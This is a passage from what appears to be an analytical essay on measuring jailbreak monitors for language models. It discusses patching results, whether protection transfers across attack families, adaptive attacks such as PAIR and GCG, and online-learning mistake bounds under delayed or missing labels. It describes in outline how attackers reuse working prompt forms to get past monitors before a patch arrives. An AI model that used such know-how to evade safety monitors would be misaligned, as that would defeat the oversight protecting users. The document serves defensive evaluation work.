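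Nobody in this experiment tried to evade MTK. The attackers used published prompts and did not adjust them to the monitor.

### An attacker who keeps rewriting

In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) studied five automated attack methods that rewrite a refused prompt and try again, some for up to 20 tries and others for a hundred or more rounds. The defense also changes during the attack.

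Their defense rewrites prompts rather than monitoring them. A small language model rewords every incoming prompt before it reaches the target model, so that the target refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. At regular intervals, the rewriter trains on prompts that the target refused. It therefore learns from failed attacks, unlike the perceptron, for example, which changes only after a mistake. This training is meant to ensure that the target also refuses slightly altered copies of those prompts.

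If the target refuses a harmless request, the update could reinforce that error. To limit the damage, the rewriter also retrains on prompts known to be harmless or harmful. On harmless tasks, the updates made Llama 3's answers match human reference answers slightly less well, but the match was still better than with no defense.

Against Llama 3 without a defense, the five methods succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests. A rewriter that stayed fixed during the attack reduced this to between 45% and 62%, and one that kept learning during the attack reduced it to between 30% and 36%. For each attack method, the rewriter had trained beforehand only on the other methods.

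Successive prompts in such a search are near copies of one another, which creates a problem for training. Twenty similar prompts push the model's weights in the same direction twenty times, and the model may end up fitted to one small group of rewrites. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update g into a part g∥ that points along the average direction of recent updates and a part g⊥ at right angles to it. They keep only 1% of the first part:

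g′ = 0.01 × g∥ + g⊥.

Removing this step raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 by about 11 percentage points, a larger change than removing any other tested component caused.

The similarity between prompts also affects how to read a success rate. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, a search of 20 tries would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. With p = 1.3%, that is 23%. PAIR, which is allowed up to 20 tries per request, succeeded on 31% of requests against the learning rewriter, and that would imply a p of about 1.8%. So a success rate of 31% per search and one of 1.8% per prompt could describe equally strong defenses.

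But real tries aren't independent. A near copy of a refused prompt will probably be refused too, which makes a search less effective than the formula suggests. The attacker also learns from each refusal, which makes the search more effective. A developer who wants both rates therefore has to measure both. Mistake bounds avoid this problem because they hold for any sequence of prompts.

### What a small miss rate does to the count

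A patch that stops 98.7% of a family's prompts still misses 1.3% of them. The arithmetic below is illustrative. It treats the 1.3% from Peng and colleagues' benchmark as a residual miss rate, the share of a family's prompts that still get past the monitor after a patch. It also assumes that attempts are independent and all come from one family.

If the rate stays at 1.3%, another 10,000 attempts produce about 130 misses, and a million produce about 13,000. The family count stays at one, because the family had already caused a mistake before the patch.

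Now suppose that the developer patches after every new miss and each patch halves the rate. Let M be the number of misses since the first patch, so that the current rate is 0.013/2^M. If the next prompt gets through, 2^M doubles, which means that it rises by 2^M. The expected rise per attempt is

(0.013/2^M) × 2^M = 0.013,

whatever M is. Since 2^M starts at 1, its average after n attempts is 1 + 0.013n, or 131 after 10,000 attempts. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average number of misses is at most log₂(131), or about seven.

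The same argument works for other rates of improvement. If each patch divides the rate by a, the average number of misses is at most the logarithm to base a of 1 + (a − 1) × 0.013n. The table gives exact averages for a constant rate and upper limits for the three falling rates.

| Effect of each new miss on the rate | Further misses in 10,000 attempts | Further misses in 1,000,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
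| None | 130 | 13,000 |
| Falls by 10% | 26 | 69 |
| Falls by half | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| Falls by 90% | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Rate was already zero after the first patch | 0 | 0 |

The family causes one mistake in total only in the last row. In the three rows above it, misses become rare but never stop, so their total has no upper limit if attempts continue indefinitely. The first row describes a monitor whose detection rate has levelled off. If it levelled off at 90%, as AdaptiveGuard's did on its worst technique, 10,000 further attempts would produce about 1,000 misses.

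Slow patching raises these numbers. If the developer retrains once every thousand attempts and each retraining halves the miss rate, the expected number of misses in 10,000 attempts is 13 + 6.5 + 3.25 and so on, or about 26, instead of seven.

It is also hard to show that a monitor's miss rate is zero. A monitor that catches all 50 test prompts could still have a true miss rate of up to 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer would need to test about 30,000 prompts from the family, with no misses, to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

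Assuming independent attempts may be the most optimistic part of the calculation. The SAA prompts tended to get past MTK together or not at all. If the 1.3% of prompts that get through a patched monitor also share some form, an attacker who tries prompts at random needs about 77 attempts on average to find one that works. The attacker can then reuse that form, and nearly every prompt may succeed until the next patch. Over 10,000 attempts, the monitor could miss more than 9,900 prompts instead of 130.

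## Whether patching one family helps against others

A patch for one attack family may also stop attacks from another. If this never happens, the developer makes at least one mistake on each family that can beat the monitor. If it always happens, one patch stops them all, and the families count as one for the learner even if they have separate names in a taxonomy.

Most patches probably protect partly against other families. Suppose the monitor misses a share q of the prompts from a new family, and attackers send n of them before the developer patches it. The expected number of misses is q × n, and if attempts are independent, the chance of no miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. If patches for other families have lowered q from 40% to 20%, a hundred attempts produce about 20 misses instead of 40, but at least one prompt almost certainly gets through in both cases. Partial protection therefore reduces the number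 of missed prompts much more than the number of families that get at least one prompt past the monitor.

### Six updates to one monitor

Ming and colleagues followed Sangfor's monitor through six rounds of updates by a system called SESG, and recorded how each patch affected the monitor's handling of threats that the patch didn't target. They started from the version that Sangfor put into service on March 30, 2026. Three rounds responded to attack techniques: rewriting a request in classical Chinese, role play, and stating a request in mathematical notation. The other three responded to types of harm that the monitor hadn't learned: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

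Sangfor's security team supplies a description and at least thirty examples of a threat, and language models then generate about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half benign. If the threat is an attack technique, the models derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to plain requests from ten categories of harm. They also apply the rules to harmless requests, so that the monitor doesn't learn to block requests just for being written that way. If the threat is a new type of harm, the benign samples all stay on the same topic as the harmful ones. For example, the benign samples for the gambling patch included material that discourages gambling.

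SESG keeps every sample that the current monitor gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easier ones. It then trains a new monitor, starting from the underlying language model, on all the samples it has kept so far. The new monitor can go into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, SESG generates new data. In all other cases, SESG adds a second stage of training that concentrates on the remaining errors.

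The score is F1. If the monitor catches C attacks, misses M and raises A false alarms, then

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A),

here multiplied by 100. The table lists the threats in the order in which Sangfor patched them.

| Threat | Type | Before any patch | After patches for other threats only | After its own patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical Chinese | technique | 72.68 | none yet | 96.65 |
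| Territorial misinformation | harm | 21.56 | 24.62 (one patch) | 98.98 |
| Dangerous safety advice | harm | 60.96 | 70.00 (two) | 99.21 |
| Gambling | harm | 52.42 | 59.97 (three) | 98.61 |
| Role play | technique | 84.13 | 87.33 (four) | 98.44 |
| Mathematical notation | technique | 57.95 | 68.67 (five) | 97.00 |

In all five cases with patches for other threats, those patches helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the threat's own patch. For mathematical notation, five other patches together added 10.7 points, and its own patch added 28.3. For gambling, three other patches together added 7.6 points, and its own patch added 38.6.

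These figures probably understate transfer. Every round began with a threat that the monitor in use at the time had missed. If the patch for classical Chinese also stopped some other new technique, that technique never led to a round and isn't in the table.

### Fewer misses or more blocking

F1 can also rise without any improvement in the monitor's judgment. The test set for mathematical notation has 413 harmful prompts and 497 benign ones. A monitor that blocked all of them would score 826/(826 + 497), or 62.4, above the original monitor's 57.95. So at least part of the rise to 68.67 could have come from blocking more prompts of every kind. The monitor still scored below this block-everything level on each of the three types of harm just before it was patched for that type.

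Ming and colleagues also tested each version on attacks reproduced from three published papers. SESG had used none of these attacks for training. CC-BOS rewrites requests in classical Chinese, DeepInception uses role play and LogicBreak uses symbolic logic. These test sets contain no benign prompts, so A is zero and the number of misses can be calculated from the score.

| Latest patch | CC-BOS misses (of 500) | DeepInception misses (of 529) | LogicBreak misses (of 500) |
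| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 201 | 160 | 222 |
| Classical Chinese | 57 | 134 | 179 |
| Territorial misinformation | 77 | 124 | 226 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 26 | 78 | 202 |
| Gambling | 51 | 108 | 205 |
| Role play | 65 | 21 | 185 |
| Mathematical notation | about 56 | 30 | 71 |

The patch for each technique worked well on attacks from outside Sangfor's traffic. The role-play patch cut the misses on DeepInception from 108 to 21, and the patch for mathematical notation cut those on LogicBreak from 185 to 71. Patches for other threats had smaller and less regular effects. Four earlier patches had reduced the DeepInception misses by a third. Five earlier patches had reduced the LogicBreak misses by a sixth, though after the second the monitor missed slightly more than it had at the start. Each version of the monitor has only one score, so some of these changes may be chance variation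 between training runs.

These results don't clearly show whether patches for techniques help more against other techniques than patches for harms do. On LogicBreak, the two earlier technique patches removed 63 misses, while the three harm patches added 26 misses. But on Sangfor's test of mathematical notation, the harm patches account for 9.2 of the 10.7 F1 points gained. The harm patches, which include many borderline benign samples, may have mainly reduced false alarms. That would raise F1 on Sangfor's test but not affect the results on LogicBreak, which has no benign prompts.

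More training on known threats may also make the monitor worse on unknown ones. In the role-play round, the second training stage raised the monitor's scores on all five threats it had learned but lowered its score on mathematical notation from 73.19 to 68.67. But in the classical Chinese round, the second stage slightly raised the score on dangerous safety advice, which had not yet been patched, from 69.35 to 71.29.

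### A failure made of false alarms

For gambling and role play, Ming and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately. The original monitor caught only 42.58% of the harmful gambling prompts. It caught 97.38% of the harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 66.87% of the benign ones. Combined with the test set sizes, these rates give the following numbers of mistakes.

| Threat | Monitor | Missed attacks | False alarms | All mistakes |
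| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling (357 harmful, 399 benign) | original | 205 | 71 | 276 |
| Gambling | after its own patch | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Role play (1,260 harmful, 643 benign) | original | 33 | 430 | 463 |
| Role play | after its own patch | 29 | 11 | 40 |

The role-play patch cut mistakes from 463 to 40 in the theory's count, which includes false alarms. Missed attacks fell only from 33 to 29, so a developer who counted only those would conclude that the patch did almost nothing. The patch taught the monitor that role play is often harmless. A patch for some other attack could do little to reduce the number of missed role-play attacks, because the monitor missed so few to begin with.

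However, the role-play result depends on which prompts count as role play. The original monitor missed 160 of the 529 DeepInception prompts, or 30%, although they belong to the same named technique. So false alarms were the main problem on the role play in Sangfor's test set, but not on every role-play attack. The 66.87% figure is also not the false alarm rate on ordinary role play, because Sangfor deliberately collected benign prompts that its monitor had wrongly blocked, and its security team wrote extra borderline cases where there were too few.

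### New techniques and new harms

The three harm categories aren't jailbreak families in the usual sense, because they involve no disguise. The right label for territorial claims also depends on the developer's policy. Llama Guard 3, a monitor from Meta, scored 0.88 on the test of these claims, but a developer elsewhere may not want to block them at all.

If we leave out the harms, the record contains only two tests of whether a patch for one technique helps against another. Role play was tested after one earlier technique patch, for classical Chinese, and mathematical notation was tested after two. Two tests are too few to show how often such a patch helps.

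A self-updating monitor can also fail to start an update when the harm is new. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues built to update itself when a prompt looks unusual. Using training data that SESG had generated, it scored 94.49 on role play and 92.52 on mathematical notation. But the territorial claims and dangerous advice look like ordinary text, so its detector never reacted to them and no update followed. Its scores stayed at 18.80 on the territorial claims and 70.05 on the dangerous advice. Without another way to discover these failures, the monitor could repeat them indefinitely.

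### Keeping the old patches

A patch can also undo an earlier one. If the role-play patch made the monitor miss classical Chinese attacks again, a family that had already caused one mistake would cause more, and the developer would have to patch it a second time.

SESG guards against this by keeping the training data from every round and retraining on all of it. On Sangfor's own test, the F1 score for classical Chinese was 96.65 after its own patch, never fell below 95.23 and ended at 96.24. The largest single-round fall on any threat already learned was 0.83 points, on gambling. Scores on five of the six general safety benchmarks ended slightly higher than they started, though one fell by 4 points after the gambling patch and then mostly recovered. But misses on CC-BOS more than doubled between the third patch and the fifth, from 26 to 65, so a stable F1 score on Sangfor's test doesn't guarantee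 stable detection elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues updated AdaptiveGuard in place and conclude that it also retained its earlier patches, despite its weaker results on Base64 and Zulu. Updating in place takes less compute than SESG's approach, which retrains on a growing collection of data. SESG limits that growth by keeping only 50% to 70% of each round's samples.

A full round takes about 16 hours: two for the security team, five to generate data, three to check and select it, and six to train on eight high-end processors. The second training stage adds about eight hours. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours, and the company could handle only three or four new threats a month.

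Between April and June 2026, 15 threats required an update, and SESG closed 14. It failed twice on an attack that used a language with little training data, because the models that generate its samples are weak in such languages, and the security team took over. Closing a threat means reaching the required score, which still allows misses, and the final monitor let through 71 of the 500 LogicBreak prompts. Each update responded to something that had already got past the monitor in service, so the 15 threats had caused at least 15 mistakes before their patches arrived.

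Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, the company that sells the monitor, collected most of the test prompts and set the passing score. The researchers have released all nine test sets, so outsiders can use them to check other monitors. They also ran SESG on three other language models and got similar final scores. For those models they report results for only the first and last versions, so we can't tell whether the small gains from unrelated patches would recur.

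### Leaving out one type of jailbreak

A direct way to measure transfer is to train a classifier on every type of jailbreak except one, then test it on the missing type. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* by fine-tuning BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. When every type appeared in training, the classifier missed an average of 1.7% of jailbreaks over 30 runs.

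| Type left out of training | What the prompt does | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character role play | Gives the model a character | 4% |
| Superior model | Tells it to act as a more capable model | 0% |
| Sudo mode | Invokes a mode with unrestricted access | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Tells it to pretend it has no restrictions | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | Argues that breaking the rules is morally right | 8% |

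The middle three belong to a broader group that Hawkins and colleagues call privilege escalation, so leaving one out still leaves two closely related types in the training data. Ethical appeal is the most distinct type. The classifier caught 92% of ethical appeal prompts without having trained on any, though it missed twice as many of them as it did for any other type.

With an 8% miss rate, a developer would rarely avoid having to patch the new type, because the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. Ethical appeal would probably still add a mistake to the family count, although the developer would have far fewer misses to deal with than if no protection had transferred.

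The test may also have been easier than it looks. Only ten of the jailbreaks that the researchers had labelled by type were ethical appeals. To get more examples, they trained other classifiers to label the remaining prompts, with an accuracy of just over 80%. Some ethical appeals may therefore have stayed in the training data, labelled as another type. Many of the jailbreaks also mention ChatGPT, OpenAI, ethics or guidelines, so the classifier could recognize a new type by words it had learned from the others. The researchers excluded prompts in other languages and random-looking strings, where such words would help less.

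### Training on plain requests alone

The most striking evidence of transfer comes from a defense trained without any jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens or weakens the output of selected attention heads, the components of a language model that draw information from different parts of a text, without changing the model's own weights. The method learns which 20% of the heads to adjust and by how much, so that the model itself refuses harmful prompts without a separate monitor.

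In one experiment, researchers trained the defense on only 15 plainly worded harmful requests and 15 benign ones. They then tested it on five language models, using 2,115 harmful prompts divided equally among nine kinds of attack for each model. On average, the models rejected 96.44% of the prompts. Training on a mixture of plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and machine-optimized jailbreaks gave almost the same result, 96.58%.

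By this measure, the nine kinds of attack are close to a single family. But the undefended models already rejected about 71% of the attacks, so the defense reduced the share that models didn't reject from about 29% to 3.6%. One of the nine kinds was plain harmful requests, like those in the training data. Six others added machine-optimized text to a request, so the average reflects resistance to that group more than resistance to varied attacks. None of the nine used ciphers or rare languages.

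The defense also did worse than its average in some cases. It rejected 85% of human-written jailbreaks on OpenChat, one of the five models, and 85% of PAIR attacks on DeepSeek. The automatic judge disagreed with a human annotator on 3.9% of decisions about whether a model had rejected a harmful prompt. That disagreement rate is about as large as the reported failure rate, so the small difference between training on plain requests and training on the mixture means little.

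The defense still answered 98.5% of ordinary benign prompts, so it didn't achieve this by refusing everything. The refusal rate on benign prompts with alarming words, such as a question about shooting a goal in football, rose from 8.6% to 10.3%. But these prompts don't test the problem that Sangfor had with role play, because they are harmless requests written in ordinary form rather than like jailbreaks.

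### Why the results differ

The kind of defense explains part of the difference. The models that Obidov and colleagues used had already learned to refuse harmful requests. If most jailbreaks work by weakening that refusal, a small adjustment that strengthens it could help against many of them at once. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports something similar for a model that takes images as well as text. The researchers used examples of one type of harm to find a pattern in the model's activations that separates successful jailbreaks from refusals, and a defense based on that pattern also worked on four other types. Sangfor's monitor, by contrast, still had to learn that some topics were harmful, which it couldn't do by getting better at recognizing disguises.

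However, detectors that use the model's activations don't always transfer to new attack families. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested detectors that compare a prompt's activations with those of known benign and malicious prompts. One of them caught 94% of malicious prompts in a test that included a type of attack absent from training, and it wrongly flagged about 10% of benign prompts. But the same method failed on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. Training on five to ten examples of these attacks greatly improved its detection of them, and its precision on the original test data stayed about the same.

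That contrast suggests that similarity between families matters at least as much as the design of the defense. A single innocent-looking turn has little in common with a prompt that contains the whole harmful request. Hawkins and colleagues' results also support this, since the defense did better on types with close relatives in training than on ethical appeal, although the difference is only a few percentage points. A developer could therefore raise or lower a transfer score by choosing test families that are more or less similar to the training families.

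The experiments also selected their attacks differently. Hawkins and colleagues used a fixed collection of jailbreaks, regardless of whether their classifier could catch them. Sangfor's rounds started with threats that had already evaded its monitor, which excluded the easy cases of transfer. Neither experiment let an attacker respond to the defense, but Obidov and colleagues did for two attacks, GCG and PAIR. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to a request, and PAIR rewrites the request after each response. The table gives the average share of attacks that the five models rejected.

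| Attack | No defense | Trained on plain requests, fixed prompts | Same training, attacker adapts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 69.5% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 81.5% |

When the attacker adapted to the defense, the share of PAIR attacks that the models failed to reject tripled, from 6.2% to 18.5%. For GCG, it rose from 4.4% to 11.1%. The defense still helped considerably, since the undefended models had failed to reject about half of the PAIR attacks. But a developer who had tested only fixed prompts would have underestimated these failure rates, even though the attackers used no new family.

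## When a measured curve can be compared with a mistake bound

Peng and colleagues plot the share of attacks that succeed on a fixed test set against the number of examples the developer has seen. A mistake bound instead limits the total number of wrong labels over a sequence of prompts. That total never falls, even if every patch lowers the success rate. To compare a published curve with a bound, the developer must convert the rates into a total and check that the theorem's conditions hold.

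### From rates to a running total

Suppose that after j patches the monitor misses a share qⱼ of attacks and wrongly blocks a share fⱼ of harmless prompts. If aⱼ attacks and bⱼ harmless prompts arrive before the next patch, the expected number of mistakes is

(a₀q₀ + b₀f₀) + (a₁q₁ + b₁f₁) + (a₂q₂ + b₂f₂) + …

A test set can supply q and f, but a and b depend on the traffic. A monitor might miss 40% of attacks at first, 5% after one patch and 1% after two. If 100 attacks arrive in each of these three intervals, it misses 40 + 5 + 1 = 46. If news of the attack spreads and the intervals bring 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attacks, it misses 40 + 50 + 100 = 190. In the second case, misses per interval rise from 40 to 100 even though the miss rate falls from 40% to 1%.

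The conversion also assumes that future attacks resemble the test set, but real attackers will favor whichever technique still works. If q comes from an attack success rate, the total counts successful attacks, which may be fewer than the attacks the monitor missed.

Montasser and colleagues convert in the other direction, from a mistake bound to an error rate. They run a learner against one fixed attacker and keep the first version of the classifier that withstands k random attacks in a row. If the learner has mistake bound M and changes only after mistakes, it produces at most M + 1 versions. A version that fails against more than a share ε of attacks passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the chance of keeping such a version is at most (M + 1)(1 − ε)ᵏ. With M = 19, ε = 1% and k = 600, that chance is at most about 5%, and the developer needs at most about 12,000 attacks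 to find a version that passes. The guarantee covers only the attacker used in the test, and a stronger one may succeed far more often.

### Late labels

In the online game, the true label arrives before the next prompt. Suppose instead that it arrives τ rounds later than that. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method that works for any learner, and credits the version for fixed delays to earlier work by Weinberger and Ordentlich. The developer runs τ + 1 copies of the learner and uses them in turn. The label for a copy's last prompt arrives before that copy's next turn, so each copy runs as if there were no delay. Some rule in the class correctly labels all the prompts a given copy receives, so each copy makes at most M mistakes, and together they make at most (1 + τ) × M.

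A single halving monitor satisfies the same bound as hundreds of monitors in rotation, which no company would run. To show this, we select the monitor's first mistake, then the first mistake it makes after the correction for that one takes effect, and so on. At each selected mistake, at least half of the surviving rules were wrong, and the monitor removes them before the next selected mistake. So there are at most log₂(N) selected mistakes. Every other mistake falls in the waiting period after a selected one. Each selected mistake and its waiting period cover at most 1 + τ rounds, so the monitor makes at most (1 + τ) × log₂(N) mistakes in total. The same argument works for the Standard Optimal Algorithm, with the Littlestone dimension in place of log₂(N).

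An attacker can cause the maximum number of mistakes by repeating a successful prompt until the patch arrives. A monitor that gives identical prompts the same label until it learns something new will mislabel all 1 + τ copies.

For example, if attackers make 20 attempts an hour and a patch takes 16 hours, as at Sangfor, 320 more attempts arrive during the wait. A bound of 3 missed attacks becomes 321 × 3 = 963, and a bound of 19 becomes 321 × 19 = 6,099. Strictly, τ includes harmless prompts too. But to bound missed attacks alone, the developer can count only the attempts, because each wait contains at most 320 more attacks no matter how many harmless prompts arrive.

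The wait begins when the attack gets through, so it includes the time the company takes to notice. If that takes three days, the delay is 88 hours and the factor is 1,761. When delays vary, Joulani and colleagues' method needs one more copy than the largest number of labels outstanding at any time, so the factor depends on the largest backlog rather than the average wait.

Delay causes far fewer extra mistakes if the prompts arrive at random. *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback* (Mesterharm, 2005) gave separate techniques for prompts chosen by an adversary and prompts drawn from a distribution. In the random case, as Joulani and colleagues summarize the later results, the delay adds to the learner's losses instead of multiplying them. Ignoring constant factors, a bound of 19 with a delay of 320 would grow to about 340. Prompts from attackers who share a working jailbreak are closer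 to the adversarial case.

On a graph of cumulative mistakes, delay makes each rise taller. It doesn't stop the curve from levelling off eventually.

### Blocked prompts that nobody checks

Once a monitor has blocked a prompt, the developer may never find out whether it was harmless. Learning theorists call this kind of feedback "apple tasting", because the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Letting a prompt through corresponds to tasting the apple. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, whose users rarely check the mail it discards.

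Suppose attackers and users send a million prompts, consisting of 1,000 different prompts repeated 1,000 times each. At most one of the 1,000 is harmless. If the monitor blocks them all, it may raise 1,000 false alarms on the harmless one. If it lets each through once to learn whether it is harmless, it may miss 1,000 attacks. Either way, the worst case is about 1,000 mistakes, the square root of the number of prompts sent.

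With full feedback, this problem has a mistake bound of 1. Raman and colleagues show that under apple tasting, the expected number of mistakes on such a class, with unlimited possible prompts, grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of prompts. The earlier problem with exactly one harmful prompt still leads to only one mistake, because letting every prompt through reveals every label. The Littlestone dimension is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether a curve levels off or keeps rising.

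Raman and colleagues restate a result by Helmbold and colleagues from 2000 that separates the two kinds of error. If a learner with full feedback misses at most A attacks and raises at most B false alarms, a randomized version of it with apple-tasting feedback makes at most

A + 2√(T × B)

mistakes on average. With A = 10, B = 9 and a million prompts, that is 6,010 instead of 19. With four million prompts it is 12,010.

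The formula comes from letting through a small random share p of the prompts the learner would block. This releases at most p × T extra attacks, and it takes 1/p false alarms on average to discover each of the learner's B errors. The sum p × T + B/p is smallest when p = √(B/T), where it equals 2√(T × B). In the example, p is 0.3%, so the monitor could deliberately release up to 3,000 attacks.

That would be reckless where one answer can do great harm, but a jailbreak monitor, unlike the apple taster, can have a reviewer read a blocked prompt without the model answering it. If reviewers check a random 1% of blocked prompts and the monitor learns from what they find, the expected total is at most 10 + 9/0.01 = 910, regardless of traffic. Checking 10% lowers this bound to 100.

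A learner can also do without randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) describes a simple strategy for one special case. The learner counts how many blocked prompts each surviving rule would have allowed, and tastes only when some rule's count reaches √T. For general classes, the paper uses a weighted version of this idea and proves that the learner makes at most about √(L × T × log T) mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension. Some classes force a deterministic learner to make about that many mistakes.

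A developer working through stored prompts can choose which to check first, but a live monitor can't. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner that receives all n cases at the start and picks its own order. Depending on the class, the number of mistakes stays constant or grows no faster than log n, roughly as √n, or in proportion to n. Choosing the order helps for some classes, but it wouldn't help with the thousand repeated prompts above.

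### Successful attacks that nobody finds

Apple tasting still assumes that the learner sees the label of every prompt it lets through. Peng and colleagues likewise assume that the developer can detect jailbroken answers after the model has sent them. In deployment, however, the developer finds only some of the successful attacks.

Suppose the developer finds each missed attack with independent probability r, and the monitor changes only when the developer finds one. Then each correction corresponds to an average of 1/r misses. With r = 10%, a mistake bound of 19 allows an average of up to 190 missed attacks, of which the log records 19.

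If r is zero for some family, the bound gives no limit, and the log shows a flat line. Ming and colleagues report that customers are the main way of finding harmful topics their monitor hasn't learned. In one case, a bank noticed requests for help with gambling. A family that no customer complains about might never be recorded. Peng and colleagues expect detection to work better if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use strategies similar to those of malicious users. If that isn't so, r could be lowest for the most dangerous attacks.

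### False alarms, wrong labels and new policies

The mistake bound counts false alarms, which published attack curves leave out. Harmless prompts usually far outnumber attacks, so even a low false alarm rate can account for most of the mistakes. If a monitor receives 50,000 harmless prompts a month and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it makes 50 mistakes a month and passes a bound of 19 within two weeks.

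Resetting the threshold after each patch, as Peng and colleagues do, makes the comparison with a mistake bound even harder. It holds the false alarm rate roughly steady, so the total number of false alarms grows in proportion to traffic and eventually exceeds any fixed bound. A developer who follows this practice shouldn't expect a finite bound on all mistakes to hold.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. The halving monitor can restart with the full list each time it runs out of rules, as it can when the developer isn't sure which disguises work. If k of the recorded labels are wrong, it runs out at most k times. For a million rules and k = 5, it makes at most 5 × 20 + 19 = 119 mistakes, counted against the recorded labels.

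Under apple tasting, wrong labels can make a deterministic learner make many more mistakes than a randomized one. Chase and Mehalel show that, for a broad group of classes, a deterministic learner's mistakes grow roughly as √(k × T) when k is large, while a randomized learner's grow as k + √T. For k = 100 and T = 1,000,000 prompts, these formulas give 10,000 and 1,100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

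These results help only if k stays small. An automatic judge that is wrong 4% of the time mislabels about 400 of every 10,000 prompts, so even a flawless monitor would seem to make about 400 mistakes. As the record gets longer, the number of label errors grows, and so does the number of measured mistakes.

When the developer changes the policy, a different rule becomes the right one. A halving monitor may already have discarded that rule, and then its mistake bound no longer applies. If the developer restarts the monitor after each change, it makes at most M mistakes in each period between changes. Four changes in a year give five periods, so with M = 19 the limit is 5 × 19 = 95 mistakes. The developer also has to judge each prompt by the policy in force when it arrived. Otherwise, after a decision to permit more biology questions, last year's correct blocks would count as false alarms.

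### New families that keep arriving

A bound on mistakes counted by prompt also limits how many non-overlapping families can contain a mistake, so no fixed bound can hold if new families that beat the monitor keep arriving. If such families arrived at the pace Ming and colleagues report, 15 new threats in two months, the twentieth would arrive in the third month and exceed a bound of 19.

A developer can respond by enlarging the hypothesis class whenever a new family appears. Each larger class may have its own finite bound, but the monitor can make as many mistakes as each bound allows, so the total number of mistakes has no limit. In that case, all three curves on the graph keep rising in steps. The family curve can level off only if attackers run out of new families or the existing patches begin to stop new families.

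### One record, three curves

The record below is simulated from fixed rates, with no random variation. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a month. They start with ciphers in month 1 and add role play in month 2, rare languages in month 4 and stories in month 7. As before, ciphers and rare languages form the disguise family, and role play and stories form the framing family.

In a month with a new technique, 100 attempts use it before the patch arrives three days later, and the monitor misses 40% of them. It misses 1% of all other attempts, so a month with a new technique has 40 + 9 = 49 misses and any other month has 10. The developer also retrains on the other misses after three days, but the 1% rate never improves. The monitor also receives the 50,000 harmless prompts a month from the earlier example and wrongly blocks 50 of them.

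| End of month | Missed prompts | Techniques | Families | False alarms | All mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 98 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 198 |
| 4 | 157 | 3 | 2 | 200 | 357 |
| 7 | 226 | 4 | 2 | 350 | 576 |
| 12 | 276 | 4 | 2 | 600 | 876 |
| 24 | 396 | 4 | 2 | 1,200 | 1,596 |

Plotted by month, the family curve steps up twice and is level from month 2 onward. The technique curve steps up four times, the last in month 7, and is level after that. The prompt curve rises by 49 in each month with a new technique and by 10 in each of the remaining months, so it becomes less steep after month 7 but never levels off. The curve for all mistakes is steeper than the prompt curve because false alarms add 50 every month.

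The usual success-rate curve would look excellent for this monitor, since for each technique it would fall from 40% to 1% after one patch and stay there. The family curve would look just as good, and a developer who showed only these two curves could make it seem that the problem was solved in month 2. But in the second year, attackers still get 120 prompts past the monitor without inventing anything new.

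### What the comparison can establish

Suppose the developer believes this monitor behaves like a halving learner with a bound of 19. A hundred attempts arrive during each three-day wait, so the delay raises the bound to 101 × 19 = 1,919 missed attacks. The record reaches only 276 in the first year, and at 10 a month it wouldn't pass 1,919 until the fifteenth year.

The proof of the delay bound gives a much quicker test. The developer counts a mistake only if the monitor made it after the correction for the last counted mistake was in service. For a halving learner, this count can't exceed 19, whatever the delay. In the simulated record, the remaining misses come about three days apart, so at least every second one counts, which makes about five a month. The count passes 19 in about the fourth month, even without the false alarms.

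When a count exceeds a correctly proved bound, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false for that record, and the developer has to find out which. If the class is small enough to search, the developer can check whether any rule in it fits every label in the record. For Ashkezari's bound, the rule must also fit the permitted forms that nobody sent. If no rule passes this check, the sequence wasn't realizable. If one does, another assumption failed, perhaps because labels were late or missing, or because the learner doesn't update as the theorem requires.

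If the missed attacks alone exceed a bound on all mistakes, they refute it, because false alarms can only add to the total. But the total can still exceed the bound when the missed attacks don't.

A record that stays below its bound usually shows little. For a network with a billion parameters, the halving bound is 16 billion mistakes, which no record is likely to reach, so even a terrible monitor would stay below it. If nobody has calculated a bound for the monitor, its record can't be compared with one. Even with a valid bound of 19 and a record of 12 mistakes, the monitor could still make up to seven more.

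A level family curve supports the claim that the mistakes the developer found during the measured period came from no new family, given those family borders. It doesn't confirm a bound on prompts, since in the simulated record the family curve is level but the prompt curve would pass any limit.

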